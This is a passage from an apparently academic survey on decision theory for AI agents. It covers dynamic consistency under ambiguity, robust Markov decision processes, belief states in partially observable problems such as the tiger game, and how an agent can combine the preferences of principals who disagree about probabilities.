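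In the earlier example of the lift, the robot also came to prefer another program, but only if the lift stopped at the second floor. In the urn example, neither announcement leads the agent to prefer black. If the ball is yellow, both plans win, and if it isn't, the agent prefers red. Under the Bellman recursion, if one plan is at least as good as another after every announcement, and better after one that has positive probability, it must also be better beforehand. This holds for any reward R, any positive discount factor Γ and any single set of transition probabilities, so no choice of these can reproduce the agent's preferences.

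*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar 2002) models the example as a decision process with a starting state, a state for each announcement, and final states for the colours. The agent always knows which state it has reached, but it doesn't know the transition probabilities. The chance of each announcement and the later chance of red both depend on the same unknown number of black balls.

An agent can avoid this problem by sticking to its plan, but its choice after the announcement then depends on what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. If yellow paid nothing, for example, the agent would have planned to bet on red from the start. Epstein and Schneider rule out this dependence with an axiom that only what can still happen matters, much like the principle that Bowling and colleagues defended for goals. Without this axiom, the current state and the possible futures no longer determine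 what the agent should do.

### The repair, and what it costs

Epstein and Schneider keep the worst-case rule but require the set of distributions to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the probabilities of the next announcement from one member of the set and the probabilities after each announcement from other members.

The original set for the urn is not rectangular. If there are sixty black balls, the assistant is certain to announce "not yellow". If there are sixty yellow balls, a ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red. Combining the first of these probabilities with the second makes red certain from the start, although only thirty of the ninety balls are red. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original set includes this distribution, and the worst cases change accordingly:

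| Bet | Worst chance in the original set | Worst chance in the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the rectangular set, the agent is consistent, since it plans to bet on red and then does so, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice. It also values a bet on red at only 1/9, even though it knows that a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider use a narrower range, with between 15 and 45 balls of the colour that corresponds to black. The two plans are then worth 2/3 and 1/2 in the original set but about 0.44 and 0.50 in the rectangular one, so rectangularity still reverses their order. Iyengar remarks that rectangularity in effect requires an independent copy of the urn for the second step, and calls the result "a very counterintuitive prior".

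Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will see. If the assistant announced whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is 1/3 whatever proportion of the other balls is black. So a designer who adds a sensor to a robot may have to change the set of probabilities the robot plans with, even before the sensor has produced any data.

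In return, Epstein and Schneider get a theorem that closely parallels the one for a single probability. Their axioms require the agent to satisfy a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions at every point, and never to rank a plan lower now if it will be at least as good after every possible announcement. With some further conditions, these hold if and only if the agent maximises its worst expected discounted utility over a rectangular set and updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. The utility of a plan h at time t then satisfies

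V(t, h) = u(h now) + β min E[V(t + 1, h)],

where the minimum is over the probabilities for the next step only. The axioms determine the discount factor β and the set uniquely, and the utility function apart from its zero and its unit. To measure utilities, the theorem still requires lotteries with stated odds.

Epstein and Schneider accept that the urn is a problem for dynamic consistency but argue that many other cases are not. Suppose an agent watches a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step, and is sure only that the chance of going up is between 0.4 and 0.6 each time. If the chance may differ from step to step, every combination of chances in that range is possible, and the set is rectangular from the start. They also distinguish the laws that an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, which may be larger because it also reflects the agent's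 reasoning backwards from the end. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it means that the agent may act on a worst case that it knows to be impossible.

Other theories of unknown odds face similar limits. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) gives a comparable condition for agents that assign weights to the possible distributions instead of looking only at the worst. Suppose such an agent considers sixty black balls and sixty yellow balls equally likely, and scores a bet by averaging the square roots of its two possible chances of winning. Before the draw, a bet on black or yellow scores 0.82 and a bet on red or yellow scores 0.79. After the announcement "not yellow", Bayes' rule raises the weight on sixty black balls to 3/4, and the agent again reverses its plan, because red now scores 0.68 and black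 0.61.

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that under a standard monotonicity condition, the recursion requires constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that raising the utility of every outcome by the same amount doesn't change how cautious the agent is about unknown odds. The recursion therefore excludes an agent that worries less about unknown odds when it is better off.

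### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers use rectangular sets because transition probabilities estimated from data contain errors, and the best policy can be very sensitive to them. Iyengar gives each state and action its own set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities. For a finite series of decisions, the highest value that a policy can guarantee satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of E[r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)],

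where V(s′) is the guaranteed value with one fewer decision left. One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then chooses the worst probabilities. Iyengar claims that the recursion gives the correct value if and only if the sets are rectangular, so that the adversary's choice at one step never limits its choices at another.

In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui construct the sets from data by including every distribution under which the observed transitions are sufficiently likely. For the grid robot with 800 good moves in a thousand, the direct plan met the designer's requirement even at the bottom of the 95 per cent interval, so planning for the worst case leads to the same choice as using the best estimate.

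The worst case can be misleading when the probability is unknown but fixed. Suppose the delivery robot's chance of climbing the ramp may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and a contract pays 1 if its first climb succeeds and 1 if its second climb fails. If the chance is the same on both climbs, the expected payment is 1 whatever the chance is. But if the adversary can choose again before the second climb, it picks 0.1 and then 0.9, and the expected payment falls to 0.2.

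Nilim and El Ghaoui note that the problem seems hard to solve when the probabilities are fixed, so they let the probabilities change over time as a cautious approximation. They show that with discounting, the difference between the two worst cases shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Iyengar suggests that the choice between fixed and changing probabilities should depend on how quickly the environment changes. Changing probabilities suit a driver who returns to a junction after traffic has had time to change, while fixed ones suit a data network that may use a connection many times before its delays change.

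Robust methods also take more computation. In Iyengar's preliminary experiments with randomly generated problems, the robust version of a standard algorithm took about twice as long as the ordinary version on problems with 500 states and nearly five times as long on problems with 2,000.

A more serious drawback is that the sets P(s, a) stay the same however much the agent observes. Suppose the set for the ramp contains only 0.1 and 0.9. Even after a hundred successful climbs, the robot still plans for a chance of 0.1 and takes the lift for 0.6. Robot A, which started with even odds, would have switched to the ramp long before then. The designer can re-estimate the sets as data come in, but a robot that plans with the current sets ignores what it could learn from a climb.

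### Are Ellsberg's choices a mistake?

A Bayesian can take the reversal as evidence that the original preferences were irrational. Yellow pays the same in both bets, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. An agent that foresees its own change of mind also has a reason to avoid information, because it can secure a value of 2/3 by committing to black in advance but expects only 1/3 if it waits for the announcement. It would therefore give up almost a third of the prize's utility to avoid a free and truthful report, which an expected-utility maximiser with a single prior would never do. And if nothing distinguishes black from yellow, the obvious single prior gives each colour a probability of 1/3, which makes the agent indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices.

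The opposing case is stronger when there is no such symmetry. Formenti summarises an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a prior is arbitrary to the extent that it lacks support from frequencies or a real symmetry. The principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that one can't tell apart, doesn't distinguish symmetry in the evidence from symmetry that merely reflects ignorance. For the two engineers who put the chance of a robot falling down a stairwell at one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, indifference between "falls" and "doesn't fall" would give a probability of one half, which neither would accept. Both engineers' figures are coherent, but if neither engineer has evidence for theirs, choosing one figure could decide, for no good reason, whether the robot may use the corridor.

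Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers Bayesian theory essentially correct for agents that have formed consistent judgements about everything relevant to their decision. He denies that rationality requires people to have opinions about everything, and points out that we are often too unsure to assign probabilities at all. On this view, a single prior is an idealisation that suits some agents and some problems.

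This supports using a set of probabilities, but it does not show that the agent should judge everything by the worst member of the set. Another rule is to prefer one act to another only if every distribution in the set favours it. An agent that follows this rule has no preference between the two plans for the urn, before or after the announcement. If every distribution favours a plan after each announcement, the agent also never ranks that plan lower beforehand, whether or not the set is rectangular. But the rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, which violates Completeness, and a single reward function requires a complete ranking.

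A Bayesian can also reply that the boundaries of a set of probabilities may be as arbitrary as a single probability. In the urn example, the count of balls gives the range from 0 to 2/3. But for the stairwell, someone has to decide whether to include a probability of one in 100, and a worst-case agent's decision may depend entirely on that choice.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, treats sets of distributions and Bayesian inference as complementary tools. An agent with data but no assumptions about the form of its environment can use a set of distributions and choose the action whose worst case across the set is best. An agent that can justify a particular family of models can use Bayesian inference, which generally needs less data but may lead to a permanent bias if the family is wrong. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it leaves open how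 an agent should act when it suspects its family of models is wrong.

### When every model may be wrong

In the urn example, the agent knows that its set contains the true proportion. Formenti uses "ambiguity" only for this kind of case, and "misspecification" for the possibility that the truth lies outside the set. His thesis builds on axioms that Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci published in 2026 for an agent that has reasons for its models but fears that none of them is correct.

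The simplest version starts from one model q and considers every other distribution p, with a penalty for departing from q:

V(f) = min over p of [expected utility of f under p + λD(p‖q)].

D(p‖q) is the relative entropy, which is zero if p equals q and grows as p departs from q. A small λ means the agent has little confidence in its model.

Suppose an engineer's model gives the robot a 0.9 chance of climbing the ramp. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the formula reduces to −λ log(0.9e^(−1/λ) + 0.1). With λ = 0.5, the climb is worth about 0.75, so the robot prefers it to the lift, which is worth 0.6. With λ = 0.25, the climb is worth only about 0.54, so the robot takes the lift. This caution protects the engineer to some extent if the true chance is 0.1. The example also weakens the case for a single prior, because even an agent with a definite model may reasonably decline to maximise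 expected utility under it. But someone still has to choose λ, and data about the ramp don't determine how much the engineer should distrust the model.

An agent with one model and this penalty can still calculate values backwards from the end, because applying the formula to the values after each announcement gives the same result as applying it to the whole problem. But if q gives each colour in the urn a probability of 1/3, the agent is indifferent between Ellsberg's bets. It needs several models to prefer known odds. If it includes every mixture of black and yellow and takes the worst result, it ranks the bets as the maxmin agent does and reverses its plan after the same announcement. The 2026 axioms therefore extend the case against a single prior but don't remove the conflict between Ellsberg's choices and dynamic consistency.

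Formenti applies them to repeated games in which players see only part of what the others do. He studies steady states in which each player's action is best given models that the resulting feedback can't refute. More informative feedback leaves fewer such states, but greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect. Robot B, which took the lift for both its deliveries, was in a similar state on its own. If it could also watch other robots climb the ramp, it might learn that the ramp was better than it believed.

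## What changes if the agent sees only part of the state?

An agent that sees only part of the state has to act on beliefs about it, but its probabilities can still be objective. A blackjack player's odds, for example, come from the deck and are the same for anyone with the same view of the table. Partial observability does change how much the agent has to remember and what its preferences can be about.

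### Beliefs as states

A partially observable process adds observations and their probabilities to a Markov decision process. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra write O(o | s′, a) for the probability that the agent observes o after action a brings it to state s′. The reward R(s, a) still depends on the true state, which the agent doesn't see.

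An agent that responds to the latest observation alone does the same thing in every place that looks the same, so Kaelbling and colleagues give it a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a),

with the sum over the old states s. The sum predicts where the action leads, the factor in front favours states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

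Their example is a corridor of four squares with a goal on the third. The agent recognises the goal, but the other three squares look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent in place. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares. It moves east and doesn't see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are then 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure it is at the east end, even though its view has never changed.

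As in the Bayes-adaptive process, the agent knows its own belief. Given this belief, the rest of its history adds no information about the current state, so beliefs form a Markov decision process that the agent observes fully. The reward in this process is the original reward averaged over the agent's belief, ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s)R(s, a), and a policy that is optimal for this process is also optimal for the original problem.

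Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this reward looks strange, since the agent seems to earn it just for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that if the transition and observation functions are correct, the belief gives the true probability of being in each state, and ρ is the true expected reward. The starting belief must also be correct. They call this belief the agent's "subjective probability". It does belong to the agent, but that doesn't mean another rational agent could reject it. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, state the condition on the model explicitly when they say that their method finds control strategies "given a complete model of the environment".

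So the transition function, the observation function and the starting distribution are all premises. Two agents who accept the same premises and see the same signals will reach the same beliefs by Bayes' rule. If they see different signals, their beliefs will differ, but they can remove the difference by sharing their signals. Robots A and B at the ramp couldn't settle their disagreement this way, because they disagreed before either had seen anything.

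### The tiger problem

In the best-known example of a partially observable process, an agent faces two doors. A tiger is behind one, with equal probability for each, and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the door with the tiger. It can also listen, in which case it loses 1 and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

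Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. It then assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being behind the left door, so opening the right door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left, the probability rises to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and opening the right door is worth about 6.7. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the probability returns to 0.5, and opening either door is worth −45.

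The table also includes an agent that wrongly believes the signal is correct with probability 0.95.

| Signals, all from the left | Probability of left, signal at 0.85 | Value of opening right | Probability of left, signal at 0.95 | Value of opening right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 | 0.50 | −45 |
| One | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| Two | 0.97 | 6.7 | 0.997 | 9.7 |

With one action left, listening is worth −1, so the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. After one signal, only the mistaken agent is that sure. It opens the right-hand door, expecting to gain 4.5, but loses 6.5 on average. Its arithmetic is correct, and it has seen exactly what the accurate agent has seen.

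The same mistake can also be harmless. With two actions left, the mistaken agent values opening the door immediately at 3.5, because the tiger then moves behind a random door and the last action can only be to listen. It values listening first at about 7.7, so it listens again, as it should. When the game goes on indefinitely with a discount, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the optimal policy is simply to keep listening until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. With a discount factor of 0.95, the mistaken agent arrives at the same policy, but it values the game at about 43 when the game is really worth about 19. This error would hurt the agent only if it had to pay to enter.

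An agent with a less reliable signal should gather more evidence before acting. If the signal is correct with probability 0.65, Kaelbling and colleagues report that the agent needs a lead of five signals before it opens a door. An agent that still assumes the probability is 0.85 opens a door at a lead of two. It is 97 per cent sure of its choice when it should be 78 per cent sure, and each time it opens a door it loses 14.7 on average instead of gaining the 6.7 it expects.

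An error in the starting distribution counts only once, however many signals arrive, whereas an error about the signal's reliability enters again with every signal. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), a review of the field, accordingly treats incorrect starting distributions as a separate problem from incorrect models. Suppose two keepers agree that the signal is 85 per cent reliable, but the second thinks the tiger prefers the left side and starts with a probability of 0.9 that it is there, instead of 0.5. Both hear it on the left. With one action remaining, the first keeper should listen again. The second is 98 per cent sure the tiger is on the left, values opening the right door at about 7.9 and opens it. If somebody placed the tiger by tossing a coin, the second keeper's starting probability is wrong. If nobody knows how the tiger came to be there, both starting probabilities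 are opinions, and so are the beliefs that follow from them.

With two doors, the loss from a wrong starting distribution shrinks to zero as the error does. *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018) shows that when the hidden state can vary continuously, the loss may persist even if the assumed distribution converges weakly to the true one, roughly meaning that it places its probability closer and closer to the right positions. Suppose a drone hovers exactly on a border, where filming incurs a large fine. Its model places it a metre inside its own territory, then a centimetre, then a millimetre. Each model predicts no fine for filming, but the actual fine stays the same however small the error becomes.

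### What the preferences are about

In the tiger problem the rewards come with the problem. A theorist who wants to derive them from preferences first has to decide whether the preferences concern what the agent observes or what is really behind the doors. Bowling and colleagues treat both cases. A subjective goal is a preference relation over the agent's own histories of observations and actions. An objective goal is a preference relation over the histories that a designer observes, which may contain more. (The words have nothing to do with subjective and objective probability.)

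The agent's history of observations and actions may not be enough to determine the reward it received. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version of the game, the signal that follows opening a door is pure noise. An agent that hears the tiger on the left and opens the right door may have met the tiger or found the reward, and its history can be the same in both cases. The true rewards are −100 and 10, so no function of the history can give the correct reward in both cases.

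We can instead give each record a utility equal to its expected reward, such as −6.5 for "heard left once, opened right", and every policy keeps its correct expected value. But the expected reward depends on the whole record, not only on its latest entry. Suppose an agent has one action left and has just heard its second signal, from the left. If the first signal also came from the left, opening the right door is worth 6.7 and is better than listening, but if the first came from the right, opening that door is worth −45 and is much worse than listening. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and the action has to rank the two actions the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong in one of them. A variable discount doesn't help, since it multiplies both options by the same factor.

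Bowling and colleagues show that the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. If u(h) is the utility of history h, the reward for a further transition t is u(h · t) − u(h). They point out that such a reward may be useless to an agent with limited memory. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows the reward to depend on the latest transition alone. Under that axiom, a transition may weaken the agent's preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. The tiger example violates the axiom because the first signal reverses the agent's preference.

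The utility of a record also depends on the signal's reliability. The record with a utility of −6.5 would have a utility of 4.5 if the reliability were 0.95. Bowling and colleagues say that goals make no reference to the environment, which is true for an agent that values its observations for their own sake. But if an agent uses its observations as evidence of something else, its utilities already contain a model of its sensors. Replacing the microphone would therefore change the utilities of the records, even if preferences about tigers stayed the same.

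Objective goals avoid this. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues consider a partially observable process in which the designer sees the hidden states and the agent's actions. If the designer's preferences over these histories satisfy the five axioms, then a reward r(s, a) and a discount γ(s, a) exist that depend on the hidden state. The 10 and the −100 are then the designer's evaluation of what is behind the doors, and do not depend on how well the agent hears. The designer applies the discount before sending each reward, so the agent only has to add up what it receives. The designer's states may also record past events, such as whether a parcel has already arrived, which allows some goals to depend on those events.

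This is the better arrangement for anyone who wants to keep utilities and probabilities apart, but it needs a designer who can see behind the doors. A simulator's designer can, because the program stores the tiger's position. A designer who has only the agent's microphone would have to send an estimated reward, based on some figure for the microphone's reliability. People who judge behaviour they only partly see have much the same problem. The reward signal also gives the agent information it would not otherwise have had, since an agent that receives −100 knows where the tiger was. In this game the knowledge comes too late, because the tiger has already moved, but if the tiger stayed put, the agent would no longer need to listen.

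### Making states out of histories

Pitis offers a more general way to handle cases where the past matters, which is to treat histories as one internal state if they end in the same state and leave the agent with the same preferences. Pitis gives DRQN as an example of an agent built along these lines. DRQN adds a recurrent connection to the Atari-playing program DQN, which lets it carry information from one step to the next.

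His histories consist of states the agent has seen. If the agent sees only signals, histories must instead consist of observations and actions, and the next observation may depend on the whole history. Two histories can then share an internal state only if they lead to the same predictions as well as the same preferences.

In the tiger game, histories that lead to the same belief meet both conditions. An agent that has heard "left" once has the same belief as one that has heard "left, right, left", because the two opposite signals cancel out. The belief depends only on how many signals one side is ahead of the other since a door was last opened. This lead can be any whole number, so the game has infinitely many internal states, even though it has only two hidden states and two signals. To act optimally in the long run, the agent has to distinguish only five of them, from two signals ahead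 on the right to two ahead on the left. The construction keeps the rest because it has to preserve the agent's preferences between all policies, including those the agent would never use. If policies may be random, then for any two different leads there is a pair of policies that the agent ranks in opposite orders.

Pitis warns that the number of internal states can be uncountable, but this can happen only if there are uncountably many actions. With finitely many states and actions, one can list every history in order of length, and there can't be more internal states than histories. An agent that stays in one place but can open a throttle to any level between 0 and 1 has uncountably many actions. If its preferences depend on how much fuel it has used, it needs a separate internal state for each of the uncountably many possible amounts.

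Belief states can also be too numerous to list in a table. A belief about two doors can be any probability from 0 to 1. An agent with finitely many actions and signals can reach only countably many of these from a given starting belief, but that can still be infinitely many. A real agent has to compress its history, and it may merge histories that call for different actions.

### Optimal policies without a reward

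If preferences may concern whole histories, it isn't obvious that an agent can always act well on them. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies this question for agents with a limited view. Its model, the Direct Preference Process, has finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps. The probability of the next observation may depend on the entire history. In one example, a language model talks with a user, whose messages are the observations and may depend on everything said so far. The Direct Preference Process has no hidden states, but it takes the probability of every observation after every history as given.

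The agent has preferences over probability distributions of complete trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, it leads to a distribution at least as good as any other policy would. This is a strict requirement because no other policy can be better, either at the start or later.

Completeness and transitivity are not enough to guarantee such a policy. In one counterexample, an agent starts with a green light and acts twice, each time pressing button 0 or button 1. After each press, the light turns green or red with equal probability. If the trajectory is certain to begin with "green, button 0, green", the agent wants to press button 1 as often as possible. Otherwise it wants to press button 1 as rarely as possible. At the start, no policy can guarantee a second green light, so the best plan is never to press button 1. But if the agent presses button 0 and the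 light turns green, that beginning is now certain and the agent prefers button 1, so no policy is best at both points. The agent abandons its plan much as the maxmin agent did with the urn, although here it knows every probability.

A condition called consistency rules this out. If B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a lottery must not make the lottery worse. The main theorem is that if the preferences over distributions of possible trajectories are complete, transitive and consistent, then the agent has an optimal policy that requires no randomising. A policy is optimal if the agent could never do better by changing only its next action and then returning to the policy.

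The proof works backwards from the last step. The agent has finitely many actions, so there is always a best one. One step earlier, each action leads to a lottery over the next observations, and by consistency, choosing the best continuation after every observation can't make this lottery worse. The argument doesn't use utilities, but it requires a single set of probabilities for the observations, because these are the weights in the lottery.

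Consistency is weaker than Independence, which also requires the converse, that B is at least as good as A if replacing A with B doesn't make the lottery worse. Colaço Carr and colleagues show the difference with an agent that prefers any plan that avoids some unacceptable event to any plan that risks it. The agent ranks the safe plans by expected utility and the risky ones only by the probability of the event. Suppose it prefers a prompt delivery to a late one. If we mix each with the same 10 per cent chance of the event, the agent becomes indifferent between them. These preferences violate Independence and Continuity, so no reward function represents them, but they are consistent and an optimal policy exists. A second example uses one utility function to break ties in another, like the pairs of numbers in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. It satisfies Independence and violates only Continuity.

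Colaço Carr and colleagues conclude that researchers should explore methods of learning from preferences that don't assume a reward. Their two examples give this conclusion only limited support. In both, the agent's attitude to risk rules out a reward, and would do so even if the agent saw everything. Preferences that satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms have a reward over histories however little the agent sees. The theorem also requires the reward to rank every possible distribution. In a single finite environment with known probabilities, a large enough penalty for the unacceptable event would give an ordinary reward whose optimal policies are also optimal for the first agent.

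Their results on memory bear more directly on partial observation. Suppose the agent retains only some feature of its history, such as the last few messages. An optimal policy based on this feature exists exactly when each group of possible histories with the same length and feature has an optimal action in common. In the tiger game with one action left, the latest signal fails this test. The histories "left, left" and "right, left" end in the same signal, but the only optimal action is to open the right door after the first and to listen after the second. The lead passes the test because it determines the agent's belief about where the tiger is.

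This test requires the agent's designer to know the optimal actions, so Colaço Carr and colleagues add two conditions that are easier to check and together guarantee that the feature is enough. The first is that the preferences depend only on how often each combination of feature and action occurs, with each time step given some weight, and are complete, transitive and consistent over these frequencies. If the preferences over frequencies also satisfy Independence and Continuity, the first condition is equivalent to a reward that depends only on the feature and the action. The second condition is that histories of the same length with the same feature give the same probabilities for the next observation and lead to the same next feature. The lead in the tiger game meets both conditions. Colaço Carr and colleagues call the second a strong assumption. A language model that retains only the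 last few messages violates it whenever the user's next question depends on something said before those messages.

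## What if people whose preferences are combined disagree about the probabilities?

A household robot may have to act for two people, Alice and Bob, who want different things and expect different things to happen. Because they disagree about probabilities, there may be no utility function that respects the preferences they share. A single agent with a doubtful probability may choose badly, but it still has a coherent utility function.

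### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual way to combine preferences is to add up utilities. John Harsanyi gave an axiomatic argument for this in 1955 (separate from his argument from a veil of ignorance), and Pitis applies it to prospects. Suppose that Alice's preferences, Bob's preferences and the combined preferences on which the robot acts all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that whenever Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, the robot is indifferent too, which Pitis calls Pareto indifference. Then, for every lottery L over prospects,

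V(L) = c + w_A V_A(L) + w_B V_B(L),

where V_A and V_B are Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, w_A and w_B are fixed weights, and c is a constant. The same weights apply in every state and under every policy. They are meaningful only once someone has chosen a unit for each person's utility, because the axioms leave the units open.

Pitis requires the robot to respect unanimous indifference but not unanimous preference. He argues that if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the robot should be free to do the opposite of what the sociopath wants. The weights can therefore be negative. If the robot must also follow unanimous preferences, the weights are positive.

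The proof starts from Pareto indifference, by which two lotteries that have the same value for Alice and the same value for Bob must have the same value for the robot. The robot's value therefore depends only on theirs. Two lotteries L and M can be mixed by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability α and giving L on heads and M on tails. Alice values this mixture at α times her value for L plus (1 − α) times her value for M, and the same rule holds for Bob and the robot. The robot's value must then be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values plus a constant, because only functions of that form always preserve such averages.

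The argument needs Alice, Bob and the robot to share one α. If Alice thinks the coin lands heads nine times in ten and Bob thinks one time in ten, their values for the mixture lie at different points between L and M, and the robot's value can't lie at both. The prospects also require agreement on the transition probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's use of lotteries allows people to differ in their tastes but not in their beliefs. They find this restrictive because everyone wants peace and prosperity, and much of politics is disagreement about how to get them.

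### A bet that both people want

Suppose Alice thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. The robot can let them bet for a prize, so that Alice gets a utility of 1 if it rains and Bob gets 1 if it doesn't, with 0 for the loser. Or it can split the prize, which gives each of them a utility of 0.6 whether or not it rains. Alice and Bob both expect a utility of 0.9 from the bet, so both prefer it to the split.

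If the robot weights the two people equally and uses a single probability p for rain, the bet is worth p + (1 − p) = 1, because exactly one person wins it in any weather. The split is worth 1.2, so the robot prefers the split for every value of p.

Unequal weights can make the robot choose the bet here. If Alice has a weight of 0.8 and Bob 0.2, and the robot shares Alice's forecast, the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the split 0.6. But this doesn't work for every choice. Alice is indifferent between getting 1 if it rains and getting 9 if it stays dry. If Bob gets nothing in either case, he is indifferent as well, so the robot must be indifferent too. This requires p × w_A = 9(1 − p) × w_A, so either p = 0.9 or Alice has no weight. Bob is indifferent between getting 9 if it rains and getting 1 if it stays dry, and the same reasoning gives p = 0.1 or no weight for Bob. Since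 p can't be both 0.9 and 0.1, the robot must give at least one of them no weight.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published a general impossibility result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin published another for Savage's framework in 1995. According to *A Story of Consistency* (2023), Hylland and Zeckhauser's result concerns cardinal preferences, which include how strongly people prefer one thing to another, whereas Mongin's concerns ordinal ones.

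The robot can avoid this problem by adding 0.9 times Alice's utility in rain to 0.1 times her utility in dry weather, and doing the reverse for Bob. It then respects every preference they share. But it no longer satisfies the axiom of state independence that Anscombe and Aumann used to derive probabilities, because it would rather help Alice when it rains and Bob when it doesn't. This would be odd in a person, but an agent holding the stakes of a bet has to favor whoever wins it.

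### Weights that follow the predictions

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what such an agent does over time. It acts for several principals, who may be people, companies or states. Each principal has their own partially observable decision process, with their own beliefs and utilities, but the agent's actions and observations are the same in every process. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal's outcome is judged by their own beliefs.

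With two principals, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are starting weights w_A and w_B for which the agent, after any observations o and past actions a, chooses its next action to maximise

w_A P_A(o | a) E_A + w_B P_B(o | a) E_B.

Here P_A(o | a) is the probability that Alice's model assigned to those observations given those actions, and E_A is Alice's expected utility according to her updated beliefs. The agent uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and gives more weight to whoever predicted the observations better.

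To prove this, Critch and Russell imagine a weighted coin flip, hidden from the agent, that decides whether the world works as Alice believes and outcomes are scored by her utility, or works as Bob believes and outcomes are scored by his. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is best in this combined world for some weighting of the coin. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the side whose model predicted them. The coin exists only in the proof, and the weights are priorities, although the formula updates them like probabilities.

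If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole prize is then worth 0.9, compared with 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for splitting it, so the robot gives it to Alice. If it stays dry, the robot gives it to Bob. Critch and Russell's own example is a cake that Alice is 90 per cent sure will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure will be green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake 20. By their own beliefs, betting the cake on its colour is worth 27 to each, while sharing it is worth 20. An agent with fixed weights can't match this. It always divides the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between a third and two thirds, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the same person whatever its colour. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which the principals have the same beliefs, because their predictions are then equally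 good and the weights keep their ratio.

The drawback is that the shift in weights outlasts the disagreement. Suppose two owners share a delivery robot and start with equal weights. The first has robot A's beliefs about the ramp and gives the first climb a 0.5 chance of success, while the second has robot B's beliefs and gives it a 0.26 chance. After one success, the ratio of their weights is 0.5 to 0.26, or about 1.9 to 1. After a long run of successes, it approaches 2.5 to 1. By then both owners predict almost the same chance of success for the next climb, but the first still has about two and a half times as much influence over everything the robot does, including which parcels it delivers first. An owner who had given the observed results a probability of zero would permanently lose all influence.

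Both owners accepted these terms in advance, since each expected to gain from them. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. They also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. This is a demanding assumption for Alice and Bob, who would each probably want to know why the other was so confident before staking a prize on the weather. The result is meant to make joint ownership attractive to parties who would otherwise compete, such as two nations that might race to build separate military AI systems. Whether they find it attractive depends on what they expect to get, even if their expectations are wrong.

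### Agreement for contradictory reasons

One can also question whether the robot must respect a shared preference for a bet. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling off the duel at 0, so each prefers to fight if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6. They can both be that confident only if at least one of them is wrong. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4. Gilboa and colleagues claim that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, but they don't claim that society should stop it.

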